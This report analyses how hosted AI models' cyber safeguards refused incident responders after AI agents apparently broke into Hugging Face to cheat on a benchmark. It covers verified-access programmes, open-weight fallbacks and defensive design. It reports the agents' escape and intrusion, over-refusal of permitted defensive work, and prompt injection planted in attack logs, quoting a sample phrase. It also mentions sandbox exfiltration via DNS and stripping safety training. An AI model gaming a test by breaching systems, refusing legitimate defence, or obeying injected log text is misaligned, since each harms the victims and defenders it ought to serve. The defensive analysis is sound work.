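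The usual answer is to monitor activity across requests. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to detect abuse spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. OpenAI has added monitoring to GPT-6 Astra that can stop activity flagged as potentially unauthorised.

Such monitoring is limited because an attacker can use several accounts or providers, or run an open-weight model for the most suspicious parts. Linder and colleagues expect that looking at sequences would catch more split attacks, but not all of them. Defenders also may not want another company to retain their attack logs for a month.

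Poorly designed monitoring could make refusals worse for responders. Suppose a system adds up the suspicious subjects across a customer's requests. A team working through a log like Hugging Face's would submit exploits, stolen keys and command-and-control traffic over an afternoon, and together these would look like a complete attack.

A better system would add up how much the model's answers contribute to an attack. A search script, a copying script and a way to clear the logs together make a usable tool, while even a thousand explanations of an old attack give very little help with a new one. Irregular's contribution rating would be a natural starting point, although Linder and colleagues leave extending it in this way to future work.

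### Finer distinctions in 2026

During 2026, developers began to build more of these distinctions into their products. When the default GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit, it can offer related defensive help instead. In OpenAI's example from May, this included a tool to check for affected software versions, and rules for searching logs for signs of the attack. A vulnerability researcher who needs the exploit still wouldn't get it, but a responder might get most of what they wanted.

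OpenAI kept a similar boundary for GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. That result covers requests on all subjects, so the improvement for security teams could be larger or smaller.

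Anthropic's clearest new distinction is its rule allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. The rule is based on content, but it is also a rough test of who is asking, because outsiders often lack the source code. That test is less reliable for open-source software, whose code is available to everyone. The rule could also hinder responders if the classifier mistakes their analysis of compiled malware for a search for vulnerabilities.

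Anthropic also revised Fable 5.1's classifier to interrupt benign work less often, and says incident response and containment are among the tasks that improved. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on defensive traffic that it had run for Opus 5, and Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

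In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example, which suggests that Anthropic reduced false positives without letting more attacks through. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a test on which a filter scores 100% can't show whether harder attacks would now succeed. Sonnet 5's results show that a trade-off remains. Its filters blocked less defensive work than Fable 5.1's but missed some harmful requests to find flaws in compiled programs.

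The most direct test of whether the newer filters can recognise a responder's work would be to rerun the July log through them. Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face appears to have done this and published the result.

Both companies now allow code review and patching for everyone and block exploit writing by default, which matches the ratings in Illustration 3. Both are more cautious about captured malware. OpenAI reduces refusals for vetted defenders on work that includes malware analysis and reverse engineering compiled programs, and Anthropic's October warning that malware analysis may be interrupted applies to users it hasn't verified.

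## Verified access for security professionals

When a developer can't tell from a request who is asking, it can check the user instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this and loosen the safeguards for users who pass. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". These safeguards limit what attackers can do with the models, but defenders also need the most capable tools.

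Anthropic and OpenAI both had verified-access programmes before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in mid-April 2026, when OpenAI was already running Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Both companies have since widened their programmes and split them into tiers.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

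Until October 2026, the programme had one level of access and covered only Claude Opus and Sonnet. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. Anthropic gives these terms as of early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unblocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids |
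| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Defense Access, the easiest tier to get. Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Companies give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work. Organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and will stop accepting API keys for this tier.

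Red Team Access requires much more evidence. Applicants must attest to measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, plus a redacted report, work contract or client reference.

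Some uses stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic turns some applicants away because of where they operate or whom they serve. In October, it listed the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In July, it said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

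For API customers, approval doesn't take effect until an administrator assigns the access to a workspace other than the default one. If a responder's software still sent requests from the default workspace, the ordinary filters would still apply.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI split its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August 2026. OpenAI gives these terms as of late November:

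| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Code review, patching, threat modelling | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Advanced authorised security testing and vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Those models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised cyber models |

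According to OpenAI, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. An organisation applies through an administrator, who may have to describe its security work and how it will use the models. OpenAI's help pages give no target for review times. OpenAI also says that Daybreak isn't available in every region and that support staff can't override a failed verification.

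According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removes the filters around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's training still makes it refuse some dual-use requests. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
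| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these tasks, so a vulnerability researcher who needs working exploits will probably need Red. The test is weak evidence about incident response, where the filters may cause a larger share of the refusals. OpenAI didn't publish a similar comparison for reading logs or decoding payloads, though one would be more useful to a company that has just had a break-in.

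Blue also leaves GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place, so users have to choose between that newer, stronger model and an older one that is less likely to refuse.

OpenAI lets approved users work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The programme's legal terms allow incident response and malware analysis, and forbid credential theft, unauthorised access and help for sanctioned groups. Customers must immediately report any suspected theft of their login details, and are liable if somebody uses those details to harm a third party in breach of the terms.

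### Verified access in the known cases

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme. The announcement came eight days after the last recovered attacker action and five days after Hugging Face reported analysing the log with GLM-5.2. OpenAI said the access would help Hugging Face improve its defences, and encouraged other defenders to apply. The access came too late for the first round of log analysis, and it would not have affected refusals by Claude Opus or Fable.

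Earlier approval from Anthropic might have helped Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic's programme covered Opus 4.8, which was probably the version of Opus that refused, but it didn't cover Fable. Hugging Face didn't mention applying to either company in its first disclosure.

OpenCode's case is a better argument for verified access because the company got Daybreak Blue while it was still dealing with its attackers, though nobody has said how long the approval took. The attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours, which is also Anthropic's current target for deciding on Defense Access applications. A company that applied when such an attack began could therefore meet every requirement and not be approved until the attack ended.

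Approval can be much faster. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But that was in the programme's first weeks, and one researcher's case doesn't show how long a company with several administrators and a half-working network would wait.

Approved users still get refusals, a problem verified researchers had complained about before the tiers existed. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had encountered "persistent refusals" with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is consistent with the model's 57.3% completion rate. Anthropic warns members of every tier that its models and classifiers may still block permitted work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises new customers to start with a limited defensive task because some higher-risk work may still fail.

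Contesting a refusal is awkward for a responder. OpenAI asks customers to send the error message and a short redacted description of the task, but to leave out secrets, private keys and confidential third-party data, which the blocked log entry may contain.

OpenAI's monitoring could also interrupt a whole investigation. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may suspend API access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and that this sometimes affects legitimate defensive work. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the entire organisation. A customer who needs access back before the seven-day period ends has to contact support. A responder who uploads thousands of attack commands in an afternoon seems likely to trigger such a false alarm, though OpenAI hasn't published how often false alarms affect approved customers.

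Some people have lost their approval without warning. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a user reported losing Daybreak Blue on 19 August, and another described the same problem after weeks of normal use. OpenAI later apologised for a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked those users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It isn't clear whether this error caused the problems in the thread.

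### What the developer keeps

Responders with verified access still send the attack log, including any live credentials in it, to a hosted model, and the developer usually keeps a copy. Hugging Face avoided this secrecy problem by running GLM-5.2 itself.

Anthropic requires verified users to accept data retention, with some exceptions. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this option wasn't generally available in early December.

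Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI arranges separately. Customers with zero data retention also face extra blocks on individual requests, according to *Cybersecurity checks*. A company that keeps its evidence more private may therefore get more refusals when responding to an incident. OpenAI is probably stricter with these requests as they arrive because it can't review traffic it hasn't stored.

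OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announces that customers of Amazon's cloud service can use both tiers inside their existing AWS environments. This is a partial solution. A company whose logs are already on AWS wouldn't have to send them to a new provider, but one that keeps its logs on its own machines would still have to send them out.

### Lists of approved organisations

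Siddharth Yadav, a technology fellow at the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that lists of approved organisations "cannot anticipate who will be attacked next". Hardly anyone listing likely victims would have predicted that AI agents would break into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Yadav notes that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme, which might help it but not the next target.

Yadav also says these programmes barely reach the Global South. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools. Yadav concludes that most countries should build their defences on open models.

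Yadav's article predates Anthropic's October changes, and its estimate of a few hundred approved organisations is out of date. It mostly describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme, which had roughly 150 members. By September OpenAI alone counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and since October independent researchers can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Hugging Face could probably have applied to both companies' verification programmes before July.

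But the larger programmes still don't cover most potential victims, since two thousand organisations is a tiny share of the total. An open application process mostly helps organisations that already have someone thinking about security, and many small ones won't apply for special access to an AI model before they need it. Organisations in regions where Daybreak is unavailable can't prepare this way with OpenAI at all.

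There is still a good argument for giving some defenders access first. If the maintainers of a widely used program find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that aren't on any access list. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities, but that this hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a broader effort, the Cyber Mission, which offers free scans to open-source projects and sends models and on-site engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure. This could prevent some break-ins, but it wouldn't help an unlisted company read its logs after a break-in.

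### Stolen accounts and impostors

Identity checks make it harder to pose as a defender, because producing convincing documents takes more effort than writing a sentence in a prompt. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identification and a professional purpose won't prevent all misuse, but will meaningfully reduce the risk. If an approved user misuses the model, the company has the user's name, their agreement to its terms and a record of the work.

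A thief could avoid the identity check by stealing an approved account. If any of the API keys at risk in the OpenCode breach belonged to a verified workspace, the thief could have gained looser safeguards as well as free use of the model. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys reduces the time a thief has to use one, and its December rule removes the keys.

OpenAI protects individual accounts in a similar way. Its *Advanced Account Security* turns off passwords and stops account recovery by email or text message, because an attacker may control the victim's inbox or phone number. This can delay access in an emergency, since a user who loses every sign-in method must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, and OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait.

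These are strong reasons to check people before a model writes exploits for them, but weaker reasons to make a victim wait for help reading a log. Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 treated log reading as benign. If responders need verification for this work, it is because the filters are imprecise. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough, and says that no developer Anthropic knows of has yet built safeguards robust enough to release such capable models widely.

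### OpenAI's billion dollars in credits

OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who have little money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which the company hopes defenders will use within six months. Priority goes to American water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

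The headline figure probably overstates what OpenAI is giving up, since much of it is access to OpenAI's own service at prices OpenAI sets. The credits could still matter a lot to a water utility with two IT staff, because using an agent to read an entire attack log can be expensive.

Credits don't make approval any faster, though. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest doesn't guarantee funding, model access or a particular timeline. The programme is also meant for finding and fixing flaws before an attack. A small organisation should therefore apply before anything goes wrong, even though it has the least reason to think about applying then.

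### Enrolling before an incident

Enrolling early is the most dependable way to have access when an attack begins, and companies can do it now. A company can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue, assign the access to the right workspace, and run a past attack log through each model to see which requests still fail. It should repeat the test from time to time, because approvals can lapse and new models don't always have looser safeguards.

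Keeping up with short-lived keys and new sign-in rules is modest work for a company with a security team, but it is harder for a school or a small clinic, which may never use the access. Enrolling with two developers is safer than relying on one, though the same log could trigger both developers' safeguards.

### Access through an incident-response firm

Many companies call in outside specialists after a break-in, so another option is to give the specialists access. A firm that works on hundreds of incidents would go through the checks once, and its clients wouldn't have to get approval themselves in case they were attacked.

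Anthropic already allows a version of this, which it calls a managed service. The firm's staff use Claude to investigate on the client's behalf, and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed. The firm must first join the programme and then get separate approval for each service. Anthropic aims to decide on each request in about a week. A firm that uses its ordinary access for clients without that approval breaks the terms and can lose its place in the programme.

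OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak customers use their access for clients, but it has a separate partner programme. In September it announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its cyber models. It also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides incident-response support to thousands of American public bodies, including schools and hospitals. A shared centre could give small organisations access they would not arrange for themselves. But the pilot began with a small group and focuses on checking and fixing vulnerabilities.

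Using a firm also means another company sees the evidence, besides the model's developer. The firm has to be affordable and available, which is harder to count on when one attack hits many organisations at once.

### An emergency route with later review

Hospitals often let a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency, and someone checks afterwards whether the doctor had a good reason. A model developer could similarly grant victims of a break-in temporary access at once and review the case later. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme terms describe such a route.

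OpenAI has made informal exceptions. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in API credits. It also gave Daybreak access to Hugging Face and OpenCode, which were already in contact with OpenAI about their breaches. An ordinary business, such as a furniture company whose database was stolen, has no obvious way to get the same treatment.

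A formal route would have to guard against an intruder who controls a company's email and administrator accounts and declares an emergency in the company's name. Ordinary checks, such as sending a message to a company address, would reach the intruder. The developer could instead telephone a contact registered in advance, or accept confirmation from a known incident-response firm or a national cybersecurity agency. Somebody would have to answer those calls at weekends too; the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July, was a Saturday.

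The developer could also limit what the access unlocks. For 72 hours, for example, it could let a responder reconstruct a timeline, list indicators of compromise and get descriptions of captured payloads, while still blocking new exploits and runnable copies of malware. It would keep the records for review and suspend anyone who had lied. These limits would mean that a false claimant got some explanations of attack code, but no new exploits or runnable malware.

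A route this narrow would cover most of what Hugging Face needed in July, but it wouldn't help a responder who has to write an exploit to confirm how the intruder got in. That responder would still need Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, or help from a firm that already has one of them.

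## Running an open-weight model as the fallback

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use it to read logs without asking a developer for permission. Rob T. Lee, who had tried Fable 5 on forensic tasks in June, wrote for SANS after the Hugging Face break-in that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". To test a model, a team has to find the hardware to run it, try it on real attack code and learn where its answers go wrong.

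### What the responders did with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's team began with the agents' recovered logs. According to an extract from the company's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the team matched the log entries to shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and to answers the agents had submitted to the benchmark. It also grouped the actions into clusters averaging just under three actions each. Grouping reduces the amount of reading because repeated attempts at the same trick can be explained together.

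The scrambled payloads were harder. The agents had used XOR, which combines each byte of data with a byte of a key. Applying the same key again restores the original. They had used one key for the whole campaign and leaked it in the logs. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scheme and recover the key.

According to noze, the team found four times as many exposed secrets with the key as a plain scan did. A plain scan looks for readable text shaped like a password or access token. The team deciphered most of the payloads but not all of them, so the plain scan may have found less than 25% of the secrets.

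Once the team had the scheme and the key, an ordinary script could have decoded the remaining payloads faster and more reliably than a language model. Decoding is easy to check, because a wrong key produces gibberish. The model was probably most useful for work no existing script could do, such as recognising the scheme and explaining what the decoded programs did. The team also used GLM-5.2 to help build an interface for browsing the actions and payloads.

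*AI-Driven Forensics at Scale* (Li, 2026) lists other things the responders had to establish, including how the intruder moved between machines, what it wanted and whether it still had a way back in. These conclusions are harder to check, because a plausible account of an intruder's route can be wrong without producing an error message.

Hugging Face has not published an error rate for any of this work. Its team was unusually expert and brought in outside forensic specialists. Its success is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can speed up a strong team, but much weaker evidence that a small company could trust the model's analysis of a log.

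### How much memory the model needs

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 40 billion, for each token (a word or part of a word). It therefore runs faster than its full size suggests, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion total parameters, while the model card from NVIDIA (2026) for the version Hugging Face used lists 753 billion. According to SemiAnalysis, the larger number comes from counting the parameters in the published files, and the smaller one is the developer's headline figure for the model family. The difference of about 1% hardly matters for choosing a machine.

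A model's estimated memory requirement in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. A model with 744 billion parameters needs 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits and 372 gigabytes at 4 bits. *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists higher practical minimums.

| Precision | Parameters alone | vLLM's minimum | Suitable hardware |
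|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 1,786 GB | More than one server |
| 8 bits | 744 GB | 893 GB | One server with eight H200 chips (1,128 GB) |
| 4 bits | 372 GB | 558 GB | One server with eight B200 chips (1,440 GB) |

Nvidia's 4-bit version takes up about 465 gigabytes instead of 372 because Nvidia compressed only the expert layers to 4 bits and left the rest at 8 or 16. The minimums also leave some room for working memory, which grows with the amount of text the model processes at once. GLM-5.2 can take in about a million tokens, but vLLM recommends eight B200 chips for using that full length with the 8-bit version. A team that works through a log cluster by cluster can manage with much less.

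Compression to 4 bits seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though none of the benchmarks cited here involved attack logs. Nvidia compared its version with the 8-bit one on five benchmarks. Two scores fell and three rose, all by less than one point. A user in the forum thread *Have you tested the AIME-2026 scores for this version?* got about 90% on a mathematics competition with two different 4-bit versions, compared with an official score of 99%. The user couldn't run the full model for comparison, so the test settings may explain some of the gap.

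Cheaper hardware can work, though claims about it need checking. In *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, Lorbus reports running another 4-bit version on eight 96-gigabyte workstation cards. The publisher of a third version advertised that it would fit on four 80-gigabyte cards, but later admitted in *Fits on 4× ≥80 GB GPUs* that it needed eight. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, were enough. At 128 gigabytes each, they could hold Nvidia's file but would fall short of vLLM's minimum.

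### Renting a machine or using a smaller model

A large technology company, a bank or a specialist incident-response firm can probably justify the cost of a server with eight of these chips, especially if it uses the machine for other work between incidents, but a school or small clinic almost certainly can't.

Renting costs much less for a short incident. If one chip costs $4 an hour, an assumed round price, eight chips cost about $2,300 for three days and about $280,000 for a year. A company could keep the files and instructions ready and pay for the machine only when it needs one. In *SANS - Ransomware Summit 2025*, the blogger ogmini (2025) describes a workshop on local models for forensics that used a rented GPU service because many participants wouldn't have had a GPU with enough memory.

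Renting machines makes the evidence less secret, because it goes to the company that owns them. Suitable machines may also be unavailable on the day of an attack unless the team has reserved them. Paying an outside firm to run the model as well is simpler still, but that firm could add its own filters and logging, so the team would have to test for refusals again.

Smaller models run on ordinary hardware. Another reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, would be "enough" for an attack like this one, but nobody answered with a test. At 4 bits, the model's parameters need about 14 gigabytes, which one good graphics card can hold. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* describes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that researchers adapted on one ordinary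 graphics processor in about eight hours. That model plans incident responses, so the paper doesn't settle whether a model of its size could analyze the Hugging Face payloads.

A small model might still explain individual commands or summarise decoded scripts, while ordinary programs handle searching and decoding. This division of work would suit a company that can't run GLM-5.2, provided a person connects the results.

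### Models from outside China

Some companies don't want a Chinese model in their security work, or have customers who forbid it. By December 2026 they had several alternatives, including Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

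The French company Mistral released its Large 4 model in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Its trillion parameters need 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, before any working memory, so it needs an even bigger machine than GLM-5.2 does. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B is much smaller, at 60 gigabytes, and refused only 3% of the harmless practice-server jobs in the benchmark by Jones and colleagues.

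Coding scores and website tests don't show that any of these models can analyse an attack log. A team would have to test them the same way as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 has since replaced GLM-5.2 but uses the same base model, so its memory figures should be about the same.

### Advice from the security industry

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gave the most detailed advice after the break-in. Nearly 700 chief information security officers attended its discussion on 23 July, and more than 50 security leaders contributed to its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Lee wrote that Hugging Face's response team had reviewed the post-mortem.

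The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compares an open-weight fallback to an incident-response retainer, a contract under which a specialist firm agrees in advance to help. It tells companies to check within a month that their models, including the fallback, can analyse malicious code during a live response, and to rehearse a model refusal within a quarter, along with other emergencies such as several breaches at once.

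In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia also recommends local models, especially for private data and for very large logs, where paying per request gets expensive. But she says hosted models are usually the best available and that investigators should use both. Many workflows can switch between the two, so a team could use a hosted model for routine work and a local one for payloads and credentials.

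Cisco Talos suggests auditing refusals regularly and either keeping a fallback model or using one that doesn't refuse from the start. Using a non-refusing model all the time avoids switching models partway through an investigation, but the team loses any advantage the hosted model had on ordinary tasks.

All of these advisers have something to sell. The alliance offers training on the incident, DeGrazia wrote and teaches a SANS course on local models, and Talos sells incident-response services. One of the post-mortem's editors runs the AI security company Knostic. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee helped write the post-mortem and told readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. Testing a tool before an emergency is still sensible advice, even if the advisers profit from it. Deciding how much a particular company should spend is harder, and none of them offers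 a costed answer.

### Preparing a fallback

A team with enough money and staff could prepare in seven steps.

1. List the work that already depends on AI. Cyber Security News recommends looking at where analysts actually use it, which may differ from where the company has approved it. A team that uses a hosted model only to write reports has much less to replace than one that uses it to decode malware.

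2. Choose a model and verify the files. The team should download them from the developer's official page, record the version and compare each file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) with the published one. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a fake release whose loading program fetched password-stealing malware. It is therefore safer not to run code that comes with a model. Nvidia's example launch command switches on an option that trusts such code, while vLLM's command for the same model leaves it out. The team should also keep its own copy of the files. Downloading 465 gigabytes takes about ten hours at 100 megabits per second, and the download site may itself be dealing with an attack, as Hugging Face was.

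3. Isolate the host. The machine should have no internet connection, no company credentials and no route to production systems. Staff should install all the software beforehand, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that supplied packages. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that blocking web traffic isn't enough. Researchers at the security company Check Point smuggled data out of ChatGPT's code-running environment through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI fixed that flaw in February 2026.

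4. Test the model on past incidents. The tests should include real malicious files and logs whose answers the team already knows. A company with no suitable incident could begin with Hugging Face's interactive replay of the July intrusion, which tl;dr sec recommends. Newer models may have read about that attack in training, so a good result on it would mean less.

5. Record refusals and errors separately. A model that answers every request can still miss half the stolen credentials. The team should count missed and invented findings, note how long the work takes, and run the same test on its usual hosted model.

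6. Name the person who decides to switch, with a deputy. They need a rule agreed in advance, such as switching after three refused payloads or 30 minutes without progress. If a log contains live credentials, the rule could be to start with the local model. Forrester points out that Hugging Face's responders had to judge the new model's supply chain and governance during the incident, which is a bad time to do it.

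7. Rehearse with the machine switched off. Halfway through the exercise, the organiser announces that the hosted model has started refusing. Someone then has to start the server, load the model and transfer the unfinished analysis. The team should repeat the exercise when it changes the model or loses the person who knows how to run it.

A company that rents its hardware can follow the same steps, but it should include the time needed to get a machine. If it can't run the full procedure, it could at least test a small model on a few old payloads to learn what that model can do.

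### Invented and missing findings

Language models sometimes report things that aren't in the evidence. Nvidia warns in its model card that GLM-5.2 may also omit key information or give inaccurate answers. When a team is listing stolen credentials, omissions are usually worse than false entries, because missing a stolen key can let the intruder back in, while cancelling a key the intruder never touched wastes a few minutes.

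A team can require the model to quote a log line for every finding, and use a script to check that the line exists and contains the quoted text. This catches invented evidence but not evidence the model overlooked. To estimate how much the model misses, the team can plant dummy credentials, some of them scrambled, in a copy of the log and count how many the model finds.

Hugging Face also had misleading evidence. Lee describes logs full of the agents' monologues and scattered benchmark code that looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Because the company couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The alliance likewise prefers rebuilding to reconstructing attack steps that may never have happened.

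A company with no capable model may do best to rebuild its machines and cancel every credential the intruder could reach. This approach depends much less on reading the log perfectly. But it can cause a long interruption, and it doesn't show whose data the intruder copied.

### Instructions hidden in the logs

Attackers write much of the text in an attack log. An attacker who expects a language model to read the log could name a file "ignore all activity from this server" or put a false explanation in a comment. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model treats text in its evidence as an instruction.

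Hosted models have the same weakness, but a team running its own model has to supply all the protection itself. The logs in this case contained the agents' own notes about what to do next, and a model analysing them might treat those goals as part of its task, even without any plan to deceive the defenders. Hugging Face hasn't reported that this happened.

The safest design gives the model that reads the log very little power. It can search a read-only copy and write findings, but it can't cancel credentials, change a server or send messages. A person or a separate program checks the findings before anyone acts on them. An injected instruction could still make the model overlook a server, so the team should use ordinary software to count the entries from each machine and ask why any entries are missing from the analysis.

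### Doubts about a model's origin

Running GLM-5.2 on a machine with no outside connection prevents it from sending evidence to China, which is the most obvious worry about using it. Internet access matters more than the model's country of origin, since an American model that is online could also leak a stolen key.

A developer could also train a model to overlook certain evidence or recommend a weak fix. Testing on a few past incidents would probably miss this if the behaviour appeared only in rare circumstances. Nvidia's model card lists GLM-5.2's training data as undisclosed, so an outside team can't inspect it for tampering. For the most important conclusions, the team could ask a model from a different developer to examine the same evidence independently.

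These are reasons for caution, but they aren't evidence that GLM-5.2 misled Hugging Face. A company that can't accept the risk can use one of the models from outside China, though it may get worse analysis.

### Weaker capability and no outside oversight

The best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best hosted ones, so they may take longer to recognise an unfamiliar scrambling scheme or may lose track of events in a long log. They can still help when a hosted model refuses to read the payload.

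The team also loses the developer's monitoring, so no outside company will notice if an employee uses the fallback to write malware. An intruder who reaches the machine gets a capable model inside the victim's network. The team should limit who can use the model, keep records of its work on a separate system and turn it off when nobody needs it. The model's refusals offer little protection, since Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's refusals.

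### Refusals by open-weight models

Open-weight models can still refuse because of their training, as Llama 3.3 70B did with some of the student defenders' requests in the study by Campbell and colleagues. A newer model or a small change in the instructions could raise or lower the refusal rate.

If the fallback refuses, the team can reword the request, start a new conversation or try a second open-weight model. It can also use a version whose safety training has been removed, a process called abliteration, which Talos mentions as something attackers can do. But abliteration may damage the model's other abilities, and altered versions often come from strangers, which again raises doubts about origin. For most teams, a second unaltered model from another developer is a better reserve, as long as they have tested it on the payloads that the first one refused.

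## What uneven restrictions do to attackers and defenders

A defender who can download GLM-5.2 to read attack logs has to assume that attackers can download it too. Critics of strict safeguards conclude that if attackers can always find a model that will help them, a refusal from a hosted model only hinders defenders.

### The case against restricting hosted models

David Sacks made this argument within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. He wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and that doing so only made the US less competitive (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

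Clem Delangue of Hugging Face put more weight on access. He told Forlini that attackers already use AI agents and "obviously don't respect any guardrails". He thought defenders therefore needed the same capabilities, and that open models were the fastest way to get them to everyone. He also mentioned that a provider might flag the victim's account in the middle of an incident, a risk the company's disclosure had left out.

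Sacks's argument holds only for tasks that the Chinese models do as well as Claude does. If GLM-5.2 decodes a payload equally well, for example, Claude's refusal to decode it protects nobody. Delangue went further after OpenAI admitted responsibility, writing on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions", which his company had not asked for in its disclosure.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a similar complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London who has less to gain from making it. He said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage", which he expected to grow as open models improve.

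The same story quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who agreed that the safeguards were giving competitors an opportunity but opposed simply removing them. He wanted developers to control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone the same requests.

### Customers and governments

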